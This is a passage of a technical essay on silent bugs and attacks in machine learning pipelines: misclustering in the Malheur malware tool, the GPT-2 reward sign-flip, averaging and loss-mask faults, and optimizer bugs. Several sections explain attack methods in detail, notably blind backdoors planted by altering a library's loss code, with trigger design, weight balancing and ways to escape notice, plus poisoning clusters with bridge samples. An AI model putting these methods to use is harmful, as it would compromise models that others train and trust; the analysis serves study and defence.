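| 5.2 | {1.0}, {5.0, 5.1, 5.2} | {1.0}, {5.0, 5.1, 5.2} |
| 1,000,000 | {1.0}, {5.0, 5.1}, {1,000,000} | {1.0, 5.0, 5.1}, {1,000,000} |

Changing 1.2 to 5.2 causes selective misclustering. One sample moves to the other group and the rest stay where they were, although the first sample is now alone. Malheur sets aside groups that are too small and retries them with a later batch, so the first sample might drop out of the results for a while.

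Changing 1.2 to 1,000,000 does more damage if the program scales the values. The range becomes 999,999, so 1.0 is scaled to 0, while 5.0 and 5.1 are both scaled to about 0.000004. The gap between the original groups nearly disappears, and the program puts the three undamaged samples together, which is complete misclustering.

Malheur would not fail in quite this way, because it scales each row by that row's own length. For two identical reports with four sequences each, the four values in each row would be scaled to 0.5, and the distance between the rows would be 0. If a fault replaced one of the first report's 1s with 1,000,000 before scaling, that report's row would become almost exactly 1 in that column and 0 in the other three, and the distance would grow to about 1. Every other row would keep its values, so an attacker would probably have to overwrite many rows to ruin the whole clustering.

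The result is less predictable if the overwritten value is NaN. Suppose the second of the four samples becomes NaN and the program does no scaling. Its distance to each of the others is also NaN, and the result depends on how the program searches for the smallest distance. A common search starts with infinity as the smallest distance and replaces it whenever it finds a smaller one. This search skips the NaNs, merges 5.0 and 5.1, and leaves the other two samples unmerged.

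Another common way to find the smallest distance is to start from the first one in the list, which here is the NaN between the first and second samples. No later distance counts as smaller than NaN, so NaN remains the "smallest". The check for whether it is below 2.5 is then false, so the program stops with every sample in its own group. If the damaged sample had come last, the same search would have started from 0.2 and skipped the NaNs.

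A NaN could also cause the program to treat new malware as known. In the steps that Rieck and colleagues published for sorting new reports, the program rejects a report as unknown if its distance to the nearest prototype is greater than a limit, and otherwise adds it to that prototype's group. If the distance is NaN, the comparison is false, so the damaged report would join a known group. A rule that accepts a report if its distance is within the limit would give the same results for ordinary numbers but would reject this report. Stevens and colleagues did not report a NaN in Malheur, so these outcomes follow from the published steps rather than from a test.

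### A rounding fault that moved nothing

Malheur also loses precision when it scales a row, because it calculates the row's length in double precision (binary64) but stores the scaled values in single precision (binary32). Stevens and colleagues fuzzed the program to find a file for which the lost digits would put a sample in the wrong group, but they found none. Their summary of results still lists misclustering as the impact of this fault, though it does not mark the fault as exploited.

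The small size of the error probably explains the failure. Rounding to binary32 changes a value by at most about one part in 17 million. Malheur's distances run from 0 to 1.41, so such an error could matter only if a distance were within roughly a ten-millionth of the threshold, or if the program had to choose between two almost equal distances. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, however, losing precision did lead to wrong predictions.

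### Misclustering without a bug

An attacker can also disrupt a clustering program that works as intended. In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) considered an attacker who can add samples but cannot alter anyone else's. They studied single linkage, which measures the distance between two groups as the distance between their closest members.

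In the four-sample example, the attacker could add a fifth sample with the value 3.1. It is 1.9 away from both 1.2 and 5.0, which is below the threshold of 2.5, so single linkage joins all five samples into one group. Complete linkage resists this attack better because it adds 3.1 to the group with 5.0 and 5.1 and keeps the other group separate.

Biggio and colleagues looked for the best places to put such bridges. In a test on handwritten digits, adding only 1% of attack samples scattered one of the original groups over about 34 new ones, probably because the program had to divide the data much more finely to keep the bridged groups apart. They also described how to hide a sample, which may be all that someone releasing new malware wants. Attackers move the sample's features towards the nearest member of the group they want it to join.

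A year later, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, tried bridges on Malheur itself, with Malheur's author on the team. Each new row had to correspond to malware that could exist, so they started from real samples and only added actions. Each sample kept its malicious function while its report moved towards another group.

On malware collected up to 2009, adding 2% attack samples cut the number of groups from 40 to 5, and adding 5% left a single group. Adding actions at random had no effect, because the new samples were too far from everything else and formed groups of their own. The attack was weaker on a smaller collection from 2013 and could not merge all the groups. Biggio and colleagues suggest that having fewer features left them less room to adjust the samples.

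This demonstration also depended on favourable conditions. The attacker knew all the data and the threshold, and Malheur ran with single linkage and without prototypes. The team acknowledges that prototypes would have required significant changes to the attack. Leaving them out removed an obstacle, much as Stevens and colleagues had removed one in the operating system.

### Clustering programs that disagree

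With labelled data, someone can check a suspicious result against the labels. Clustering usually has no labels, so the obvious check is to run a second program that uses the same algorithm. But such programs often disagree even when nobody has attacked them.

Yin, Neamtiu and colleagues compared popular clustering toolkits on 528 datasets in *Implementation-induced Inconsistency and Nondeterminism in Deterministic Clustering Algorithms*. They scored agreement between toolkits on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For hierarchical clustering, the family of algorithms that Malheur uses, three toolkits with default settings had low average scores, between 0.14 and 0.41, mainly because each used a different linkage rule. When they set the same rule in all three, the averages rose to 0.93 and 0.94.

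On breast cancer data with 699 cases, Matlab still placed 40 cases differently from the other two toolkits. With another algorithm, the statistics package R placed up to 43 of the 699 cases differently from one run to the next, because it adds a little random noise each time. Toolkits also differ in how they handle ties in the k-means algorithm. When a sample is equally close to two group centres, scikit-learn puts it in the higher-numbered group, while Matlab leaves it where it was.

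Even the order of additions can change the result. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (2025) found that scikit-learn's k-means does not give exactly repeatable results when it runs on several processor cores, most likely because the floating-point operations happen in random order. In binary16, for instance, 2,048 + 1 + 1 gives 2,048 if the computer adds from left to right, but 2,050 if it adds the two 1s first.

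Scaling caused one of the largest gaps between implementations. Yin, Musco and colleagues ran a version of k-means 30 times in each of eleven set-ups on DNA sequences that form two known groups, as reported in *Statistically Rigorous Testing of Clustering Implementations*. Ten set-ups found the correct groups every time, while the toolkit WEKA never scored above 0.4. WEKA's developers traced this to its default normalisation, which worked as designed, but a user would have had no warning that the groups were wrong.

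These differences can help hide an attack, since an analyst who sees two programs disagree may blame the settings. Comparing accuracy alone does not help much, because two programs can be equally accurate and still group the samples differently, as Musco, Yin and Neamtiu point out in *SmokeOut*. A comparison is more useful when both programs use the same linkage rule, threshold and scaling. Each program must also read the original reports itself, because the Malheur bug damages the feature matrix before clustering begins, and a second program given the same matrix would reproduce the wrong groups.

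### Whether bugs make attacks "strictly more powerful"

"Strictly more powerful" literally means that an attacker with a bug can do everything that an attacker with only chosen inputs can do, and more. The first part is true as long as the bug exists, because the attacker can still choose inputs. For the second part, Stevens and colleagues rely on the premises that a bug can alter rows the attacker did not supply, and that the attack needs only one file and succeeds on the first attempt.

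The Malheur bug supports the first premise. Some later research, such as *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020), also assumes that the attacker can manipulate samples already in the dataset. A memory bug is one way an attacker could gain that ability.

However, an attacker who can alter more rows does not always do more damage. Biggio and colleagues merged all of Malheur's groups in one test without changing anyone else's values. With min–max scaling, an attacker could also ruin the clustering in the four-sample example by submitting a fifth sample of 1,000,000. The bug is more useful when the attacker wants to move one particular sample of someone else's and leave the others in place, as in the change from 1.2 to 5.2. A bridge is poorly suited to that because it tends to join whole groups.

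The evidence for the second premise is weaker, because the single file worked at the first attempt with memory randomisation off. With randomisation on, a file that writes to the wrong address may crash Malheur, and the failure is no longer silent. The attacker would also need a second bug, which may exist only in certain versions of other software.

As with the hidden portrait, a patch stops the attack, while bridges keep working until the user switches to a more robust algorithm. But a patch fixes only a bug that someone has found. The Nixpkgs security tracker lists a separate memory overflow in libarchive that a crafted tar archive can trigger. Malheur's code last changed in May 2019, according to ecosyste.ms' *A Tool for Automatic Analysis of Malware Behavior*, so if it has other bugs of this kind, users may wait a long time for a fix.

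The claim as worded is too broad, because it also covers faults like Malheur's rounding. It correctly describes what an attacker can alter through memory bugs that reach the feature matrix, but which attack is more dangerous to a particular user depends on that user's setup. An unpatched copy of Malheur that accepts archives from strangers is exposed to both kinds of attack. A patched copy that reads only reports from its owner's sandbox is safe from this archive, but anyone who can get malware into that sandbox can still try to build a bridge between clusters.

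## The cost function: a sign error at OpenAI and a planted second objective

Unlike Malheur, which groups samples by distance, most learning programs have a cost function. Stevens and colleagues expected cost function bugs to come from numerical errors such as overflow and NaN. In several later cases, the code instead returned an ordinary number that measured the wrong thing, and training worked as designed but towards the wrong goal.

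### Teaching GPT-2 to write cheerfully

OpenAI had an accident of this kind in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model. A language model continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way.

No formula measures how happy a text is, so the team relied on people. Labellers hired through the company Scale AI read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. The team used these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives higher scores to continuations that labellers would probably prefer. GPT-2 then wrote about two million continuations, and the training program adjusted GPT-2's weights to raise their scores. Raising a reward is the same as lowering a cost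 with the opposite sign.

A program that only raises the score ends up with nonsense. The reward model learned from ordinary sentences, and its scores become unreliable for text that looks very different. The formula for the total reward therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The model in training writes y with probability π, and the original GPT-2 would write it with probability ρ. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model has become 20 times as likely as the original to write a continuation, the logarithm of π/ρ is about 3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. The average of this logarithm over everything the model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from the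 original.

Developers still use such penalties. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes them as protection against over-optimisation, in which a model learns too much from one reward and gets worse in situations its training did not cover.

### A night of training with the wrong sign

The accident began when a refactor, a rewrite of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged, flipped the sign of the reward. The program then trained GPT-2 towards whatever labellers disliked. OpenAI had told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, so GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when it had to continue an innocent passage.

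The team was asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The bug caused no error message, and the reward the program was maximising presumably rose as it would in a normal run.

Ziegler and colleagues call the result "maximally bad output". It was bad by the standard in the labellers' instructions, which covered mood and offensive content. The labellers did not judge whether a text was dangerous or false, so the flipped reward did not push the model towards those faults.

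The team was surprised that the text was fluent, because a flipped reward usually produces gibberish, which is easy to recognise as a fault. Ziegler and colleagues explain that the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains it in almost the same words.

### Which sign changed

Taken literally, this explanation gives the wrong result. If both terms of the formula change sign, the total becomes −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for drifting away from normal text.

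Ziegler and colleagues show that, with the intended formula, the best possible model writes each continuation with a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), where ρ is the probability the original model gives that continuation, r is its score and β is the weight of the penalty. If only the score changes sign, the probability becomes proportional to ρ × e^(−r/β). If the penalty changes sign as well, the total is highest when the model always writes the single continuation with the largest value of −r − β log ρ, which tends to be text that the original model would almost never write.

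| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | Intended formula | Only the score flipped | Both terms flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 30% | 1 | 95.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral | 69.9% | 0 | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Explicit | 0.1% | −3 | 0% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Gibberish | one in a trillion | −1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The OpenAI model behaved as in the fifth column, so the penalty must have kept its normal effect. The way the program adjusted β also supports this. In the cheerful-writing task, the program tried to hold the KL divergence near a target, raising β by up to 2% per step when the model had drifted too far. With a reversed penalty, a higher β would have caused more drift, which would have raised β again. A hundred 2% increases would make β about seven times as large, and a full run had about 1,950 steps, so the model would hardly have stayed fluent.

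The explanation does work if "the reward" means the whole of R. Flipping R reverses both terms, and flipping the penalty a second time restores it. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, an educational video script by Jai and Writer, suggests that someone deleted one minus sign in code that the program used twice, once for the penalty and once for the total. The script presents this as a plausible guess and notes that OpenAI never published the details.

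The code that OpenAI released with the paper does not settle the matter. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which describes how the machine learning company Hugging Face reproduced the experiment, says that the program calculates the penalty for each token and then adds the reward model's score at the last token. Losing the minus sign in front of the penalty there would leave the score unchanged and reward cheerful gibberish. A single lost sign could not obviously produce explicit but fluent text.

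Hugging Face's description gives the penalty without a minus sign. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, because the text describes the term as discouraging drift and the reproduction matched OpenAI's learning curves very closely. OpenAI presumably released the code after fixing the bug, so the faulty version may not appear in it. It is unclear how one change flipped the penalty twice and the score once.

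The paper also contains a sign error. Its formula for the reward model's training loss is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice, without the minus sign that a loss needs. In the film-review example, that sign was included and the cost was −ln 0.378. Code that minimised the formula as printed would teach the reward model to give the labeller's favourite the lowest score. GPT-2 would then learn to write fluent text that labellers disliked, even with no change to the penalty. This would explain the outcome, but the team stated that the bug affected the penalty, so the missing sign is more likely a printing error.

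### Fluent but not harmless

The penalty made the accident worse in one respect, since it kept the bad text readable, but its limit was too loose to keep the text close to what GPT-2 normally wrote. For the cheerful-writing task, Ziegler and colleagues allowed a KL divergence of 10, measured with natural logarithms. A model that always writes one kind of text reaches a divergence of ln(1/p), where p is how often the original model wrote that kind of text. A limit of 10 therefore allows a model to always write a kind of text that GPT-2 would have written about once in 22,000 attempts. In the example above, the move from 0.1% to 99.6% explicit text takes a divergence of only about 6.9.

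People could have caught the fault before morning. In some of its experiments the team collected new labels during training, and OpenAI says a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the sample was written. If this run worked the same way, labellers were reading explicit text while the team slept. Low ratings would not have helped. As Jai and Writer point out, each one taught the reward model more about what people dislike, and the flipped sign meant the language model was rewarded for producing it.

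Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. A labeller could use such a cord to stop training without understanding the code. The cord would work less well for a fault whose results look normal, since nobody would have a reason to pull it.

This bug happened without an adversary, but a supplier adversary who could edit the training code could cause the same damage by changing one character, and could plausibly call it a mistake. An input adversary who controls only the book passages cannot change the sign.

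Labellers are in a stronger position because their choices define the reward. If they all always picked the worst continuation, the reward model would learn a reversed ranking, and the penalty would still keep the text fluent. Scale guarded against careless or dishonest individuals by mixing in questions whose answers trusted labellers had already agreed on, and it removed those who did badly. Reversing the whole reward would therefore require corrupting the trusted labellers too. However, Ziegler and colleagues write that some of a poor labeller's answers might have reached the reward model before Scale detected the problem.

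Honest labellers also often disagreed, which makes sabotage harder to recognise. On the cheerful-writing task, two labellers chose the same continuation 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices among four. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 62% of the time.

### An average of averages

A cost function can also have the right sign and terms but weight the training data incorrectly. In October 2024, developers found this kind of bug in widely used code for training language models, including Hugging Face's Transformers library.

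A training program normally processes a batch of texts, calculates the average loss and then updates the model once. If a batch is too large for a graphics processor's memory, the program can use gradient accumulation, which splits the batch into mini-batches, adds up what each contributes to the update, and changes the model only after the last one. The result should be the same as with the full batch. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) explains that four mini-batches of eight texts should be exactly equivalent to one batch of 32.

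The equivalence depends on how the program takes the average. The correct loss for a language model is the total loss of all tokens in the batch, excluding padding (the filler that brings short texts up to a common length), divided by the number of those tokens. The faulty code averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages.

Suppose one mini-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1. The total loss is 20 + 90 = 110 over 100 tokens, so the correct average is 1.10. Averaging the two means instead gives 1.50. The correct calculation gives every token a weight of 1/100. The faulty one gives each token in the short mini-batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long one a weight of 1/180, so a token in the short mini-batch counts nine times as much.

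The reported loss does not always show this. If both mini-batches had a mean loss of 1, both methods would report 1, but the update would still give the tokens in the short mini-batch nine times the weight. The fault disappears when the mini-batches are equally long, which may help explain why it persisted for years. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a report from a team that makes training software, credits a developer named Zhaofeng with discovering the fault in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024.

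Marie had noticed that the loss was higher with gradient accumulation than without it. Unsloth reproduced this by keeping the full batch at 16 texts and splitting it into different numbers of mini-batches; the loss rose with the number of mini-batches. Other researchers had already seen the same effect when they accumulated in 32-bit numbers, which counted against the popular explanation that rounding was the cause. When Unsloth removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, which showed that the division was at fault.

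Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss in a simple case with two mini-batches of two texts. The proof assumes that short and long texts have the same total loss on average, which means that each token in a short text has a higher loss. This is often reasonable, because a model has less context near the beginning of a text, but it need not hold. If the 10 tokens had a mean loss of 1 and the 90 tokens a mean loss of 2, the correct average would be 1.90 and the faulty one would still be 1.50.

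To see whether the error affected the trained model, Unsloth compared the weights from full-batch training with those from the split versions. It trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to adapt a large model with fewer resources. The straight-line distance between the weights grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of mini-batches increased, while rounding alone accounted for 0.0068.

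Unsloth reports that its fix reduced the error by more than a factor of ten. This is hard to reconcile with the rounding figure, because 0.0286 is only about four times 0.0068. The measurements show that the fault changed what the model learned, but they only measure the distance between weights, so they don't show whether the model's answers became worse. The effect would also vary with how unequal the texts were.

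### Whether a bad default is a bug

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) traces the fault to the default loss function that each model in Transformers included for convenience. This function returned the average loss for the texts it received, without any information about the other mini-batches. The Trainer, the part of the library that runs the training, relied on this default and combined the averages. The error came from using the two together, although each was reasonable by itself.

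With the fix, the loss function sums the token losses and divides by a count that covers all the mini-batches. Hugging Face shipped a fix in less than 24 hours, although it first covered only the most popular models. The issue was an implementation bug, although the company described it as "mostly a default that should be updated by the end-user". Gradient accumulation is supposed to match full-batch training, and the code computed something else without a warning.

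Users who write their own loss functions still face part of the risk. According to the *Gradient accumulation* page of the library's current Hugging Face documentation, such a function must accept the token count and divide by it. Otherwise the Trainer divides by the number of mini-batches, as before.

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the first token of a text has nothing to predict it from. A 10-token text therefore provides only 9 predictions, and the Trainer now leaves the first position out of the count. Dividing by 10 instead of 9 would make the loss of that text 10% too small, but the loss of a 1,000-token text only 0.1% too small. Updates from batches of short texts would then be slightly weaker than they should be.

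The averaging fault could affect users without anyone attacking the library. Unsloth points out that training on several processors can suffer from the same error, because each processor may average its own share of the batch first. An input adversary who knew about the fault could still exploit it by contributing short texts to the training set, without touching the code. If every mini-batch held one text, a 10-token text next to a 90-token one would supply half of the update instead of a tenth, giving the adversary up to five times the intended influence in that example.

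### A reply that never learned to end

Developers also choose which tokens count towards the loss. When a company trains a model on conversations, it wants the model to learn to write the replies, not the user's questions. A loss mask therefore gives question tokens a weight of 0 and reply tokens a weight of 1. Every reply ends with a special token that makes the software stop writing.

In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe checking the training of five recently released models in three frameworks at Amazon. In the training of GLM-5.3-Flash, the mask gave this end token a weight of 0 as well. The model therefore learned from every word of a reply but got no training in when to stop.

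A falling loss would not reveal the mistake, because the loss still falls as the model gets better at predicting the ordinary tokens. Masking the end token also lowers the average only slightly. If a reply has 99 ordinary tokens with a loss of 1 each and an end token with a loss of 3, the average is 1.02 when the end token is counted and 1.00 when it is masked.

How much harm such a mask does depends on the model. A released model has usually already learned to end its replies, and further training might leave that ability mostly intact. A base model that has only continued text hasn't learned to do this, and it could keep writing until it reaches a length limit.

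Amazon's engineers found 61 problems in September and October 2026, of which 32 were silent. In 12 of the 61, tokens or loss masks differed from the model's official release, and 11 of those 12 were silent. Wen and colleagues attribute such problems to how frameworks handle new conversation formats, which keep adding elements such as reasoning blocks and tool use. A framework may format, split or mask these elements differently from the official version without raising an error.

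These were accidents too. A supplier adversary could cause the same fault through the framework or the template that defines the conversation format, and a mask that misses one token looks like an ordinary oversight. An input adversary who only writes conversations would have to find a text that the framework masks incorrectly.

### A second task hidden in the loss

An attacker can also use the cost function to teach a model something its owner never asked for. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Earlier backdoor attacks mostly required control of the training data or the training itself, but this one changes only the code that calculates the loss.

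The attacker gets altered code into a library that other people use. They know roughly what kind of model and data the code will be used with, but they never see the data, the training run or the finished model, which is why Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind. Trusted data offers no protection, so a company could take every picture with its own secure cameras and still train a model with a backdoor.

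One of their experiments used a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, like the small classifier described earlier but with a much larger model. The hidden task was to label every review positive if it mentioned Ed Wood, often called the worst film director of all time. For each batch, the altered code first calculates the normal loss. It then copies the reviews, replaces a random part of each copy with his name, labels the copies positive and calculates the loss on them. The stored dataset never changes, so anyone who inspects it will find nothing wrong.

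The code returns a weighted sum of the two losses:

ℓ_blind = α₀ ℓ_m + α₁ ℓ_m*

Here ℓ_m is the loss on the main task and ℓ_m* is the loss on the hidden task. The weights α₀ and α₁ cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The rest of the program treats the weighted sum as the ordinary loss and updates the model to reduce it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also show that an attacker can add another term to get the model past the backdoor defences known at the time.

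### Choosing the weights during training

The attacker has to balance the two tasks without seeing the results. If α₁ is too small, the model never learns the hidden task. If α₁ is too large, the model does worse on the main task and the owner may notice. The right balance depends on the data and the model, so an attacker who knows neither cannot set it in advance.

The altered code instead calculates the balance while the model trains, using a published method called the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm. A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. To lower the loss, the program moves the weights in the opposite direction. The algorithm computes a gradient for each task and chooses the α values that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

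minimise ‖α₀ ∇ℓ_m + α₁ ∇ℓ_m*‖², with α₀ + α₁ = 1

A model with two weights shows why this works. If the main task's gradient is (3, 1) and the hidden task's is (−1, 1), the gradients have opposite signs for the first weight and the same sign for the second. With both α values at 0.5, the combined gradient is (1, 1). A small step against this gradient lowers the main loss at a rate of 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 and the hidden loss at a rate of −1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0, so the model makes no progress on the hidden task.

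The shortest combination has α₀ = 0.25 and α₁ = 0.75, which gives (0, 1). A step against this gradient doesn't change the weight on which the tasks conflict, and it lowers both losses at a rate of 1, though the main task improves more slowly than it would by itself. The code can recalculate the balance as the gradients change during training, or reuse an earlier one to save time.

An attack with fixed weights can also work. In a test with handwritten two-digit numbers, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to add the digits when it saw one trigger and multiply them when it saw another. With equal fixed weights, the model reached 94.5% on the main task, 93.1% on adding and 94.0% on multiplying. The automatic balance raised these to 96.0%, 95.2% and 95.5%. The paper puts the gain on the main task at 3% or more, but these figures show about half that. The automatic balance is still an advantage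 for an attacker who gets only one attempt.

### How well the hidden tasks worked

The table shows the models' accuracy with the normal and altered loss code. For the hidden task, the figure before the arrow is how often a normal model happens to give the answer the attacker wants.

| Main task | Trigger | Hidden task | Main accuracy | Hidden accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Pattern of 9 pixels | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
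| Recognise objects, existing model trained further | Single pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects, existing model trained further | Toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Count faces in a photo | Single pixel | Identify one of four people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Classify film reviews | The name Ed Wood | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

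The object tests used ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Accuracy on the main task fell by at most 0.4 percentage points, a drop the owner would probably attribute to normal variation between training runs. An ordinary accuracy test cannot find the backdoor, because it contains few or no inputs with the trigger.

A normal model already labels 53% of the film reviews containing the name as positive, so the backdoor changed the outcome for only about 45% of them. Anyone who mentions the name triggers the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything further. One of the real reviews that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give as examples called a film unbelievably awful and added that even Ed Wood could have done better, but the altered model labelled it positive.

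The face-counting result is the weakest in the table but perhaps the most worrying. An owner installs a model to count the people in a room, and the same output secretly identifies individuals, for example by giving a particular number when a particular person is present. The model identified people correctly 62% of the time, even though the team had not designed it to tell faces apart.

### Tests that look only at the shape

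Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined fairseq, Transformers and fast.ai, three of the most popular codebases for training models at the time. The tests for the loss functions in these codebases checked only the shape of the result, meaning how many numbers it contains and how they are arranged. A loss is normally a single number, and a weighted sum of two losses is too, so code altered to add a second loss would pass.

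The accidental faults would also pass a check of the output's shape, because a mean of means has the same shape as a correct average, and flipping a reward's sign doesn't change its shape. Checking the value is harder, since results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and with random choices during training.

A small test can avoid most of that variation by using a few fixed inputs with answers worked out by hand. The mini-batches of 10 and 90 tokens would catch the averaging fault, because the correct answer is 1.10 and the faulty method gives 1.50. The lengths have to differ, since two mini-batches of 50 tokens would give 1.50 by either method. For the sign error, the test could check that a text labellers like gets a higher reward than one they hate, and that drifting away from the original model lowers the total reward.

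A test of the value could still miss the planted task unless it included a trained model. In the ImageNet run from scratch, the altered code left out the planted task until the loss fell below 2, to save computing time. An untrained model that guesses evenly among 1,000 categories has a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so the code would return the normal loss.

The extra calculations also use time and memory, which might give the attack away. But the attacker can limit the attack to a tenth of the batches and replace half of the inputs in those, which kept the film-review model's accuracy within about 0.3 points of normal. Memory use and speed vary so much with hardware and batch size that an owner would need reliable figures from earlier, clean runs to notice the difference.

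In 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described having people read the code as the only defence against malicious changes to open-source frameworks. A reader has a fair chance of spotting the hidden task, because the loss function creates new inputs and labels, which nobody writes by accident. A missing minus sign or a token left out of a mask is much easier to overlook and to excuse. A supplier adversary who wants deniability would prefer those bugs, even though they give much less control over what the model learns.

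## The minimisation step: lost updates and a chosen order of data

The minimisation step turns the cost into new weights. Even when the cost is correct, a bug in this step can lose the change or apply different changes to copies of the weights that should stay identical. An attacker can also influence the result by choosing the order of the data. Of the cases below, only one, a loss of precision, was the kind of numerical error that Stevens and colleagues expected. The others came from how programs lay out numbers in memory, divide work among processors or time their operations.

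### From gradient to new weight

Gradient descent multiplies each weight's gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of 2, the weight falls by 0.002. Most programs calculate the gradient on one random batch of data at a time, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

A single learning rate rarely suits every weight. If one weight has gradients around 1,000 and another has gradients around 0.01, a rate large enough for the small gradients makes the other weight overshoot. The Adam optimizer avoids this by keeping two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. At each step it updates both averages with the new gradient g and then changes the weight w:

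m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at 0, so Adam scales them up in the early steps to give m̂ and v̂. In the first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g². A gradient of 1,000 then gives a step of η × 1,000/1,000, and a gradient of 0.01 gives a step of η × 0.01/0.01, so both weights move by η. Later steps vary, but they are usually close to η or smaller, however large the gradients are.

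### An encoder that never changed

Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, traced a stalled training run to a fault in PyTorch, a popular framework for training models. She was training a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network. Its encoder turns 384 numbers into 1,536 features and keeps only the largest few, and its decoder rebuilds the original numbers from those. The loss levelled off much too early. This usually means the settings are wrong, so she spent days trying other learning rates and layer sizes, but nothing helped.

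The network was small enough for her to look at the weights directly. The decoder's weights were changing normally, but the encoder's were still exactly at their starting values.

Simon then checked the update piece by piece. The encoder had gradients, the largest about 2.35 million, so the program was computing what to change. The encoder's weights moved when she applied gradient descent by hand and when she used PyTorch's own SGD, but stayed frozen when she used Adam.

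In Adam's stored averages, the encoder's largest m was 196,000, but its v was 0 everywhere. This should be impossible, because v averages the squares of the gradients that m averages. A v of 0 should also have caused an obvious failure, since with a learning rate of 0.001, the step would be 0.001 × 196,000 / 10⁻⁸, or about 20 billion.

The encoder trained properly with 64-bit numbers, which misled Simon for a while because it suggested an overflow. But PyTorch does not support 64-bit numbers on Apple's graphics processors, so she had also moved the run to the computer's main processor. When she tried 32-bit numbers there, the encoder also trained properly. The fault was in PyTorch's code for Apple's graphics processors.

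That code treated the encoder differently because of how its weights lay in memory. A computer stores a table as one long line of numbers, so a table with the rows (a, b, c) and (d, e, f) is stored as a, b, c, d, e, f. To swap rows and columns, PyTorch can leave the line as it is and change only the instructions for reading it. The first row of the swapped table is (a, d), and reading it means skipping b and c. PyTorch calls such a table non-contiguous. Simon had initialised the encoder as a swapped copy of the decoder, and both the copy and Adam's averages kept this layout.

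Apple's graphics software could not work on non-contiguous tables at the time, so PyTorch made a temporary contiguous copy and worked on that. This is harmless if the program only reads the table, but if it is supposed to change the table, it must copy the result back. PyTorch did so in the operation that updates m, but it discarded the correct result in two others, the one that adds the squared gradient to v and the one that changes the weight.

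The two faults hid each other. If PyTorch had only failed to update v, the weights would have exploded. But it also failed to update the weights, so the user saw only a loss that stopped falling.

An engineer at Apple had already fixed both operations in PyTorch 2.4, but Simon was using version 2.2.1 because other software in her project prevented an upgrade. While testing her own repair, she found the same fault in the operations that fill a table with random numbers. As of PyTorch 2.10, these operations still leave a non-contiguous table unchanged on Macs running anything older than macOS 15. macOS 15 and later versions can handle such tables directly.

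An input adversary could not have caused the frozen encoder, because the training data do not affect the memory layout. A supplier adversary could have caused it by writing model code that initialises one layer as a transposed copy of another. Such code is common and harmless on most machines. But the attacker would gain little, because the model would learn badly rather than do what the attacker wants.

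### Copies that drifted apart

Large models do not fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so developers split them across many. *Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, describes how this affected BLOOM-176B, a language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. The program split the big layers across GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of the small normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the weights. These copies were supposed to stay identical.

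The copies drifted apart because of a bug in gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update by shrinking any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). DeepSpeed, the library that handled the training, clipped the gradients of the unsplit layers on the first GPU only. In this example, the first GPU would use (0.6, 0.8) while the others used (3, 4).

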